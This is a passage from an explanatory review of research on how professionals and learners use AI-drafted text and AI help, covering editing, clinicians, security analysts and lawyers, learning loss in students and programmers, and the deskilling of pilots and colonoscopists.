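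Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, trace the difference to how people edited. The researchers, including Bojinov, interviewed participants after the experiment. The technologists treated the article like technical documentation. They removed what they saw as marketing spin, shortened articles to below the best length for search engines, and deleted lines that invited readers to take action. One data scientist didn't understand the "catchy hooks" the AI suggested and added "random stuff" to make the article sound more like marketing.

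Many technologists simply pasted in the AI's text, according to Harvard Business Review. Some of them probably kept passages that needed work, while other technologists probably edited good passages and made them worse. To find out which mistake hurt the writing more, the executives would also have to grade the unedited AI drafts.

IG's former AI head, Olga Pirog, thought the marketing specialists could edit well because they "knew what good content looked like", and they did not need years of practice at writing articles. Knowledge of the subject may therefore matter more than practice at the exact task once AI supplies a draft, though this explanation rests on interviews and is less certain than the scores.

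The scores measure how well the articles met the company's standards, but some readers might have preferred the technologists' shorter, plainer versions. The experiment had only 12 web analysts, some working with AI and some without, so it could not detect small differences between them and the marketing specialists. The researchers designed the experiment in 2024, and a current model might write an article that needs no editing. That would help the technologists who paste the AI draft but not those who cut it.

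Rand reports that AI also cut the average time spent planning from 63 minutes to 23, and the average time spent writing from 87 minutes to 22. If the technologists saved as much time as everyone else, they produced articles of the same quality in about a quarter of the time. That would be useful to a company that needs only a passable article.

### Drafted replies to patients

Clinicians often discard the replies that AI drafts for their patients. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, examined 1,570 messages to Stanford clinicians from late 2024 and early 2025. The clinicians used the AI's draft for 132 of them, or 8 per cent. In an earlier pilot, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* reported average use of 20 per cent after five weeks. Those clinicians took as long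 to reply as before but reported less emotional exhaustion.

Even these figures can overstate how much AI text reaches patients. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 Dutch clinicians who sent 919 replies over 16 weeks. They started 58 per cent of the replies from the AI draft rather than a blank page. Only 43 per cent of those kept more than a tenth of the draft's text, which is 227 replies, or about a quarter of the total.

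Poor writing is probably not the main reason clinicians use few AI drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found that raters often judged them at least as good as clinicians' own. In live pilots, though, clinicians used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. The drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' replies. In one example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a patient wrote about knee and elbow pain. The AI drafted 103 words, including directions for finding test results that did not yet exist, and the physician sent a 59-word reply.

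The Indian eye surgeons were much more accepting, submitting 110 of 144 answers unchanged when they could edit a draft directly. Differences between their task and the Stanford clinicians' probably explain much of the gap. The surgeons answered general questions, such as whether patients can swim after surgery, and didn't have to consider a particular patient's history. The draft was also already in the answer box, so rejecting it took more effort than leaving it there.

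Drafts saved these surgeons time mainly when they left the text alone. Answers took an average of 52 seconds to write from scratch and 28 seconds when surgeons started from a draft, but those that surgeons edited took 50 seconds. A busy doctor therefore has a reason to leave small problems uncorrected. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left the draft's advice of one week because it was "not completely wrong".

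That is not clearly over-reliance, since surgeons can reasonably differ about washing hair. Other doctors, who did not know how each answer had been written, rated the answers based on drafts as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch. The answers written from scratch averaged only 90 characters, against 335 for those based on drafts, so they may have left out useful information. Relying on the AI improved the average answer, even though some errors and debatable advice remained.

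There is little evidence on whether seniority affects how clinicians use drafts. Sharma and colleagues studied nine surgeons with four to 17 years' experience, too few for a useful comparison. Chen and colleagues compared used drafts with discarded ones but did not compare clinicians by seniority.

### Good drafts or weak checking

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) found much higher use of drafts at a university's security operations centre, which monitors the university's networks for intrusions. For each alert, an analyst gathers evidence, decides whether the activity is harmless and files a report. The researchers built an AI assistant to gather the evidence and draft the report, and six analysts used it on 108 alerts. Managers had chosen these six as more experienced, but most of the centre's analysts were students, and "experienced" meant at least six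 months in the job.

The researchers compared the words in each draft with those in the report the analyst filed. The median reuse score was 96.7 per cent. This measure overstates reuse because two reports on the same incident share many names and addresses. Even a report an analyst wrote from scratch scored about 50 per cent.

Analysts mostly kept a draft nearly whole or changed it heavily. The score was at least 95 per cent on 59 tickets and below 75 per cent on 28. Similarly, when the eye surgeons strongly disagreed with a draft, they often deleted all of it and started again. Repairing a bad draft can take more work than replacing it, because each new sentence has to fit the text around it.

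The security analysts' most common edit was to remove only the recommended action. Across 108 tickets, they kept at least some of the draft's text in 91 per cent, but accepted its verdict in only 67 per cent and its recommendation in 69 per cent. They often had information about the network that the assistant lacked. For example, the assistant's drafts were inconclusive about 15 alerts caused by a common tool for making a computer reachable from the internet. The analysts closed these alerts as harmless because students on a university network often run such tools.

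These edits show that analysts used their own judgement, but the reuse score does not measure how carefully they checked the rest. An analyst who inspects every log and one who reads only the first line both score 100 per cent if they file the same draft unchanged.

There are some signs that analysts really checked the assistant's work. Early on, they would not accept its written account of what it had found in other systems. They began using the assistant much more after the researchers added screenshots of the original pages, which the language model could not invent. Analysts also filled in missing evidence on 12 tickets. One asked where an internet address had come from and found that the model had made it up.

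However, these data would not show errors that analysts missed, because Banstola and colleagues did not have independent analysts reinvestigate the alerts. A screenshot can prove that the assistant looked something up, but not that it looked in all the right places. Analysts never added an action that the assistant had not recommended, and they agreed with all 38 of its verdicts that an alert was harmless. Most alerts are false alarms, so the analysts may well have been right every time, but any intrusion that the assistant wrongly dismissed would be among those 38.

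The Stanford messages are more direct evidence, because Chen and colleagues used a language model to look for errors in both used and discarded drafts. It found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded one. Clinicians seem to have avoided drafts with obvious faults, such as the wrong patient's data or an incomplete answer. But a few less visible errors were slightly more common in the drafts they used. These included failing to send a patient for more urgent care and failing to explain when to seek further help.

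This fits the example of the patient on insulin, where the experienced surgeon corrects a false statement and misses an omission. But the evidence is thin. The differences were about one percentage point or less, and with 132 used drafts, they could come from one or two messages. The model's error labels also matched a physician's exactly on only half of the 100 messages checked. Clinicians may also have fixed some of the errors before sending their replies.

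Writers can reuse much of an AI draft because the draft is good, because they check it poorly, or both. Researchers could separate these explanations by planting known errors, including omissions, in drafts and counting how many remain in the final text.

### How lawyers check and rewrite drafts

Experienced lawyers describe several ways of keeping control of a draft. For *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) interviewed 22 legal professionals with an average of 16.5 years in the profession. Twenty used commercial AI assistants such as ChatGPT.

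Some lawyers asked a legal AI tool for a template or rough draft and then rewrote it. They told the tool which jurisdiction and clauses they wanted, or gave it earlier documents to follow. Others decided on the substance themselves before involving AI. One wrote a full draft, removed personal details, and then had AI put it into the required format. Another used AI for grammar, tone and persuasion but not for legal content. Writing first takes longer, but it gives the lawyer an independent view to compare with the AI's.

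Lawyers checked AI text by looking for its sources. One wanted systems to link each answer to the exact passage it came from, much as the security analysts wanted screenshots. Some tested new tools with questions they could already answer, or compared the output with their earlier work. One lawyer said the risk of invented content made skimming the whole document "unavoidable".

Small words in an AI draft can change a legal obligation. If the draft says that a tenant "may" repair the roof when the agreement says "must", the sentence reads equally well, but the landlord loses the right to require the repair. An experienced lawyer knows to check that word, while a novice may not notice anything wrong.

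One interviewee objected to AI summaries because "I don't know what got left out". Lawyers had this problem before AI, and some said that ordinary templates help a writer get started but can stop the writer from noticing what is missing.

Checking an AI draft can use up the time the draft saves. One interviewee found some AI drafts so inexact that revising them took as long as writing by hand. *Context Collapse* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem from interviews with 15 professionals in fields including medicine, law and design. AI output that did not fit their particular client or project left them with extra work.

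Despite their experience, one of the legal professionals was not wary of AI and called it the only way they knew to check their work "with no bias". But as with the quiz players, an AI that makes the same mistake as the lawyer could reinforce it. Lawyers who describe careful checking in an interview may also check less carefully when a deadline is near.

### Risks for novice writers

Writers who work from AI text may remember less of it and feel less responsible for it. The best-known evidence comes from *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), in which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT had three groups of 18 people write short essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. After the first session, 15 of the ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two people in each of the other groups. ChatGPT users also felt less ownership of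 their essays, and recordings of their brain activity showed weaker connectivity between regions.

The memory result is large but not very surprising, since people who paste in a sentence have little reason to remember it. The result may also depend on participants not expecting the question. In later sessions, when they knew they would be asked, most people in every group said they could quote from their essays.

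The study provides much weaker evidence of lasting harm. Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote without it and people who had written unaided could use it. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker brain connectivity than the unaided group had by its third session, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted as a sign of "cognitive debt". The education researchers Vitomir Kovanović and Rebecca Marrone objected that the unaided group had practised writing alone three times, while the former ChatGPT users were doing it for the first time. Stankovic and colleagues questioned the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results.

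*Learning Not Cheating* (2025) later reported a more encouraging result for unaided writing. Lira and colleagues randomly assigned people to practise writing cover letters with or without AI. Those who practised with AI then wrote better letters without it, and still did so a day later. People who only read an AI-written example improved about as much as those who used the tool. However, a day is a short time, and a good example can quickly teach the conventions of a cover letter. The result may not apply to legal memos, or to coding and mathematics, where separate experiments have studied learning. Still, it shows that working from AI text doesn't necessarily make people worse at writing alone.

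When novices remember little of an AI draft they edited, an error they missed can go uncorrected. A trainee who writes a letter about fasting before surgery has to look up how long the patient should fast, and may learn that the answer depends on the anaesthetic. A trainee who edits the AI's draft can send the letter without learning either. If the patient phones to ask whether a six-hour fast is safe with insulin, the trainee may not remember giving that advice and has no reasoning of their own to go back to. Asking the AI to explain the letter could repeat the mistake, so the trainee needs to check the guideline or ask the surgeon.

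## What beginners learn when AI does the work

A beginner can finish a task with AI and still be unable to do the next one alone. Teachers and managers usually see only the finished work, which reflects the tool as well as the person. To measure learning, researchers have to test everyone unaided, including a comparison group that practised without AI.

Suppose two pharmacy students, Leila and Tom, are practising dose calculations. Leila works by hand and gets a dose more than twice the usual maximum. She checks her working and finds that she used the patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms. Tom pastes the same problem into a chatbot, which converts the weight and gives the right dose. Both hand in a correct answer, and Tom finishes first. But Leila has learned to check the units, while Tom is unaware that he would have made the same mistake.

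Leila learned because she noticed that something was wrong and had to find out why. Beginners skip that work when they are given the answer. Some mistakes aren't worth making, though. Leila would have learned nothing about pharmacy by looking for a mistyped digit, and a tool that caught typing errors would have left her more time to think about the dose. Tom could also have learned from the chatbot if he had read how it handled the weight and then done the next problem himself.

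Quinn called the never-skilling argument theoretical. Several experiments have now tested its first step, that people learn less from practice when AI does some of the work.

### School mathematics with two chatbots

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in three grades in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with an open GPT-4 chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used a guided tutor, also built on GPT-4, that was instructed to give hints instead of complete answers. A third group practised without AI. All the students later solved problems unaided.

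| Compared with students who never had AI | Grades while practising | Grades once the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | Little or no loss |

These are relative changes. If a class without AI averaged 30 out of 100 in practice, a similar class with the open chatbot would average about 44. If the first class then averaged 60 on the unaided test, the second would average about 50. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would think the open chatbot was helping.

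Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used the open chatbot as a "crutch". The guided tutor prevented most of the harm, but there was little sign that its users learned more than students without AI, even though their practice grades had more than doubled. So even a tool designed for teaching can raise assisted performance far more than learning.

The two chatbots also differed in accuracy. The guided tutor's instructions included the correct solution to each problem and teachers' advice on common mistakes, while the open chatbot had to solve the problems itself and often failed. This difference probably explains part of the gap in practice grades, and it makes it harder to tell how much the hints themselves protected learning. A current model would get nearly all school mathematics right, so students would see fewer wrong answers but be even more tempted to copy.

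Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of classroom research, links the use of general-purpose chatbots without teaching support to weaker memory and critical thinking. FutureEd describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper, as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning.

### Programmers learning a new library

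Adults learning at work have different reasons to use AI than children doing exercises. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio. Trio is a library of ready-made Python code that helps a program do several things at once, such as downloading one file while it waits for another.

Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. The researchers randomly gave half of the participants an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write both solutions in full. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

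People who had used AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those who had not, according to Anthropic's published summary. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

AI helped people finish. All 26 participants who had it completed the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. The group without AI knew more about Trio afterwards, even though some of its members had completed less of the work.

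Some participants spent so long on their prompts, up to 11 minutes in total, that they saved no time. The assistant had saved time in an earlier pilot with 20 people, but those without it had struggled with basic Python syntax unrelated to Trio. Shen and Tamkin added hints about that syntax to the main study, and the time saving shrank. AI may therefore have been most useful in the pilot for removing difficulties that taught people nothing about Trio. Even so, the pilot participants who used AI also did much worse on the quiz.

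### Mistakes and debugging

The typical participant without AI ran into three errors while coding, and the typical AI user ran into one. Some errors were typos, but others forced people to understand how Trio works. For example, a programmer has to write "await" when calling Trio functions that can pause while other code runs. Without it, the function never runs and Python displays a warning, so the programmer has to find out what "await" does. The assistant's code would normally include the word, so an AI user could finish the task without noticing it.

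The difference in quiz scores was largest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining faults in code) and smallest on questions about reading code. This is consistent with people learning to debug by fixing their own errors. However, Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, and they did not experimentally vary the number of errors. The people without AI also spent more time writing code, which may have taught them something apart from the errors.

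Participants had some idea of what they had missed. Those without AI rated their learning higher. Some AI users wrote afterwards that they had felt lazy or wished they had paid more attention to the details of Trio.

These programmers were novices only in that Trio was new to them. Most had used asyncio, another Python library for the same kind of work. Twenty-nine of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years, and only four had three years' experience or less. Anthropic describes the participants as "mostly junior" in its summary, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

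At every level of experience, people without AI scored higher on average. So programming experience did not clearly prevent people from learning less about an unfamiliar library when they used AI. The study can't show whether complete beginners would lose more learning. They have less knowledge to help them understand AI-written code, but without AI they might get stuck on the first task and learn very little.

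The instructions may have encouraged people to delegate. Participants received a flat $150 and knew a quiz would follow, but the researchers told them to work as fast as they could. Someone who expected to use Trio at work for the next year would have more reason to study it. But many employees also work to deadlines, and Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning further because they require even less from the user.

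### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups by how they had used the assistant.

| Pattern of use | People | Quiz score | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had the AI check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
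| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

Two people had the AI write code and then asked follow-up questions to study it. They began in much the same way as the people who had the AI write everything, but they took four and a half minutes longer and scored more than twice as high. Two people are far too few to show that this method works better than coding without AI.

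Participants who repeatedly asked the AI to fix their code were the slowest and learned the least. They ran into errors, but the AI resolved them. Participants who asked only about concepts also ran into many errors, but they fixed them on their own and scored about as well as the people without AI. This fits the idea that people learn more from correcting an error than from running into one.

People who retyped the AI's code by hand took longer than people who pasted it in, but their quiz scores were similar, which suggests that retyping did not help them understand the code.

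Participants chose how to use the assistant, so these comparisons do not show what caused the different scores. A curious programmer may ask more questions and also read the instructions more carefully. Someone who finds Trio confusing may keep asking the AI to fix their code, in which case poor understanding would cause the heavy use.

### Fractions, reading and giving up

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, with 1,222 American adults recruited online for three experiments. In the first, people worked through 12 increasingly hard fraction problems, from 5/6 − 1/3 to problems with three steps. The researchers randomly gave some of them GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had the solutions, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply.

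After about ten minutes, the researchers removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. People could skip a problem, and wrong answers did not affect their pay. A replication used a similar procedure with fractions, and a third experiment used questions about short reading passages.

| | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
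|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, replication | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point difference in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who could not solve at least three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group with poor arithmetic could pass that test by copying from GPT-5. After all exclusions, the group without AI had lost 43 of its 163 members and the AI group six of 191, so the AI group had kept more people who were bad at fractions.

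In the replication, Liu and colleagues gave everyone three easy problems before anyone had AI, and used the results to exclude about 12 per cent of the AI group and 13 per cent of the other. They also gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked examples and removed it before the final problems, in case the sudden change on the screen was distracting. The difference in problems solved fell to six points but was still statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was not.

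Those six points could come from lost practice. People without AI had worked through 11 problems on their own, and one of the three test problems was one of those 11. Anyone who had already worked it out had an advantage over someone who had copied the answer. So the result doesn't show that ten minutes with a chatbot damaged an ability people already had.

Reduced effort seems a more likely explanation for the reading results than lost practice, because few adults become better readers by answering five questions. The AI group's skip rate on the reading questions was seven percentage points higher, counting any answer given within five seconds as a skip. If people would have answered those extra skipped questions correctly, the skipping would account for over half of the 13-point difference in scores.

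Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone starts to feel slow. They also suggest that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they can do. They did not test either explanation directly. Participants also lost nothing by giving up, whereas a student in an exam or a nurse calculating a dose has good reason to keep trying.

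### Who asks for answers

In the replication, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used GPT-5. Most of the loss was among the 61 per cent who had mainly asked it for answers.

| Use of the AI | People | Solved alone afterwards | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not used | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Never offered AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

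People who asked the AI for answers scored 65 per cent and people who left it unused scored 89 per cent, but asking for answers probably doesn't account for the whole 24-point difference. The 37 people who left the AI unused had practised in much the same way as people who were never offered it, yet they scored 12 points higher than that group. They were probably better at mathematics, or more determined, from the start.

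All the groups had scored about the same on the three easy problems at the beginning, but easy problems may not separate competent people from very good ones. They are also a poor measure of who will keep going when the problems get harder.

As a rough calculation, suppose the AI made no difference to people who asked it for hints or did not use it. The AI group as a whole would then have matched the 77 per cent scored by people without AI if those who asked for answers had solved about 75 per cent. They solved 65 per cent, so asking for answers would have lowered their score by about ten points. The other 14 points of the gap between them and the people who had the AI but did not use it would come from differences that already existed between the two groups.

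Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried to address this problem in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* by comparing people with similar starting ability. Their 132 participants solved logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. They worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without optional help, then alone again. The "AI" was a simulation that was always right. It revealed the positions of one or three objects, depending on the group, and each request reduced the reward for a correct solution.

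The researchers matched each of the 24 heaviest users, who had asked for help on more than 40 per cent of the puzzles, with someone who had performed similarly at the start but never used help. The heavy users took 116 seconds per puzzle when they worked alone again and placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly. Their matches took 78 seconds and placed 4.99 correctly. People who had used help less often did about as well as their own matches, and possibly slightly better.

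Matching on early scores is an improvement, but it can't rule out differences in motivation. Some heavy users may have grown bored halfway through the hour, which would explain both their requests for help and their weak results at the end.

Wu and colleagues also randomly assigned how much the AI would reveal, which allowed a comparison that didn't depend on how often people chose to ask. On average, people who could see three positions at a time did no worse afterwards than people with no AI, but the effect may have differed between stronger and weaker solvers. In the group without AI, the half who started out stronger finished at 4.82 correct placements a minute and the weaker half at 3.36. Among people who could see three positions, the figures were 5.19 and 2.63. The stronger solvers tended to try for longer before asking, and asked less often.

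This result is uncertain because each half had only about 20 people. If it holds up, the same tool can widen the gap in people's skills even when it narrows the gap in the work they produce. The customer support assistant helped the weakest workers most while they were using it, but that is weak evidence about who would learn most from a tool that gives answers.

### When people learn from AI

Practising with AI can also make people better at working without it. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Tutor?*, ran field experiments on lung cancer diagnosis with 576 trainees. The larger one involved 336 medical students. The researchers assigned students to have AI during training only, during later diagnosis only, in both stages or in neither.

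This design separates learning from assistance. Students who had AI only in training made their diagnoses alone, so any advantage over students who never had it must come from what they learned. The results of students who had AI only when diagnosing show how much it helps as a tool. He and colleagues found that having AI at either stage improved accuracy, and students who had it at both stages were the most accurate.

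The medical students may have gained where the mathematics students lost because the AI left them more of the work. A student can copy the answer to a fraction problem without doing any of the calculation, but a student who sees a diagnosis next to a scan still has a reason to look at the scan and work out what the diagnosis is based on. Kahneman and Klein considered quick feedback essential to good intuition, yet trainees reading scans may wait weeks for feedback. An immediate AI diagnosis can fill that gap if it is correct, but trainees who learn from incorrect ones risk mis-skilling.

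Well-chosen hints can also teach. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to solve algebra or statistics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. Only those with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those with no help. Their gains did not differ significantly from those of people with human hints, but this is weaker evidence than "equivalent" in the title suggests. The significant advantage was over no help, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot teaches better than a textbook or a classmate.

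The cover-letter experiments by Lira and colleagues are more surprising, because the AI did do the work. One version of the paper, *Coach not crutch* (2025), reports that people improved by practising with AI, even though they put in less effort than those who practised alone. Other people whom the researchers asked to predict the result expected AI to impair learning.

The type of task may explain this. A learner can see the conventions of a cover letter in a finished one, but can't see how to add fractions from the answer "17/20". AI-written code is somewhere in between, since a programmer can see the method but can also run the code without reading it. The support workers who kept some of their speed when their assistant broke down had also been learning from examples, in their case the replies it suggested.

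But good examples don't always produce lasting skill. Shen and Tamkin cite research in which consultants without a technical background did data science tasks better with AI, but lost the advantage without it. The researchers compared the AI to an "exoskeleton". Shen and Tamkin also cite experiments on everyday writing, such as performance reviews and welcoming emails, in which AI improved the work but people did no better on the next task they did alone.

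### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments tested people almost immediately. Shen and Tamkin's participants took their quiz straight after coding, and Liu and colleagues removed the AI and gave people the next problem at once. In the logic puzzles, practice and the final test took place within about an hour. The advantage from practising cover letters with AI was still there a day later. The lung cancer experiments were also too short to show whether trainees would keep what they had learned.

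A loss measured after a few minutes could fade. If people skip problems because they have just become used to instant answers, they may stop doing so within hours. Programmers who finish their first tasks without understanding Trio may learn it by using it over the following weeks. The apparent benefit of practising without AI could also fade, because people forget much of what they have just learned.

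There is some evidence that the harm can last longer. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had studied with ChatGPT did worse than their classmates on a surprise test 45 days later. The test measured how well students remembered course material, which may not be a good guide to practical skills such as debugging.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many studies of university students, found no significant difference in results between short and long periods of AI use, or between older and newer versions of ChatGPT. But even a long course can test students on its last day, and a test given then doesn't measure what they will remember a year later.

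Later work probably matters more for learning than the first task. A programmer who lets AI write two functions on Monday can still learn the Trio library by Friday if they then have to keep fixing faults themselves. If the AI fixes those too, the programmer may use Trio for a year and still not know why an async function called without "await" never runs.

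## Whether experts lose skills they already have

Experts have already had the practice that beginners may miss when AI does the work, but they can still lose skills they stop using. To show such a loss, researchers need to compare how well people worked before they had the tool with how well the same people later work without it under similar conditions, and few studies have done this.

### Pilots and automation

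Much of the older evidence on skill loss comes from aviation. In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising that something was wrong.

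*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) looked for the same pattern in airline pilots, who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation. The study tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. They averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours each.

The 16 pilots flew fairly well by hand. Only two of them ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to move the controls. Yet without either aid, the group strayed off course on only one of 48 course assignments during arrival.

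Navigation went much worse. Without the flight computer, only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and an aborted landing without a significant error. Seven missed the point at which they had to give up the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. All had once trained to navigate this way, but none still practised it.

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults and gave each pilot a faulty altimeter. All 16 noticed that something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude.

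Casner and colleagues had no earlier test results for these pilots, so they could not measure how much anyone's skills had declined. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors. Paying attention to what the automation is doing may therefore help preserve a skill, although inattentive pilots may simply make more mistakes.

Finer measurements suggest that hand flying suffers too. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and use automation heavily, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as being more than 300 feet off the assigned altitude, so they may have missed this kind of decline.

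Some of the lost skill can return quickly. ICAO's *RASG-PA Safety Advisory 10B* cites research in which pilots regained up to 75 per cent of their proficiency after as little as five minutes of practice. However, a pilot whose autopilot fails near the ground may not have time to regain the skill before needing it.

If medicine follows the same pattern, a radiologist who has used AI for years might still recognise ordinary pneumonia at once but struggle to work through an unusual scan without it.

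### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. Because the centres were in a trial, the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

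The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. The researchers used past records to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

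Before their centres introduced AI, doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The rate fell at all four centres and for most of the doctors. Budzyń and colleagues told The Hospitalist that they had expected experienced clinicians to be less affected.

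The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after, so the doctors may have missed mainly less serious growths. But those averages imply only about 90 advanced adenomas in total, so the study could easily have failed to detect a modest change.

On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3 per cent. In a trial that compared only days with and without AI, AI would appear to raise detection from 22.4 to 25.3 per cent, although the same doctors had reached 28.4 per cent before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way. However, detection would also have fallen on days with and without AI if something else had made adenomas harder to find or less common after 2021.

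### What else changed at the Polish centres

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes in the same months. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas than women. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not adjust fully for why patients came, because the reason was unknown for more than a third of patients.

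The number of colonoscopies in the study also rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that heavier workloads could have left doctors tired or short of time. But Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study never counted screening patients, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than this count. A more serious problem may be that the patients from the waiting lists were less likely to have adenomas.

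Regression to the mean could also explain part of the fall, since a few doctors may have had unusually high rates by chance in the autumn. The two centres with the highest starting rates had the largest drops, including one from 39.7 per cent to about 28. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 male doctors went from 25.2 to 22.4, a change that was not statistically significant. Nobody has a good explanation for why AI would affect women's skills so much more.

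Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues mention an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI to help detect growths. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the AI's marks might search less thoroughly without them, while still being able to search well. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether the doctors had become less thorough.

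A missed adenoma is just as dangerous to the patient whether the doctor has lost a skill or a habit. But a lost habit might return as soon as the doctor knew that AI help was no longer available.

### Later colonoscopy studies

A newer Norwegian trial tested what happens when doctors stop using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

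| Share of colonoscopies with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland: 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway: six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway: seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The two countries' rates are not directly comparable, because the Norwegian doctors counted any polyp of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma. The less experienced doctors found significantly more polyps while they had AI. Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. Three of the experienced doctors did better at the end and three did worse.

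Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish fall may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. A temporary fall would fit a change of habit better than a lost skill.

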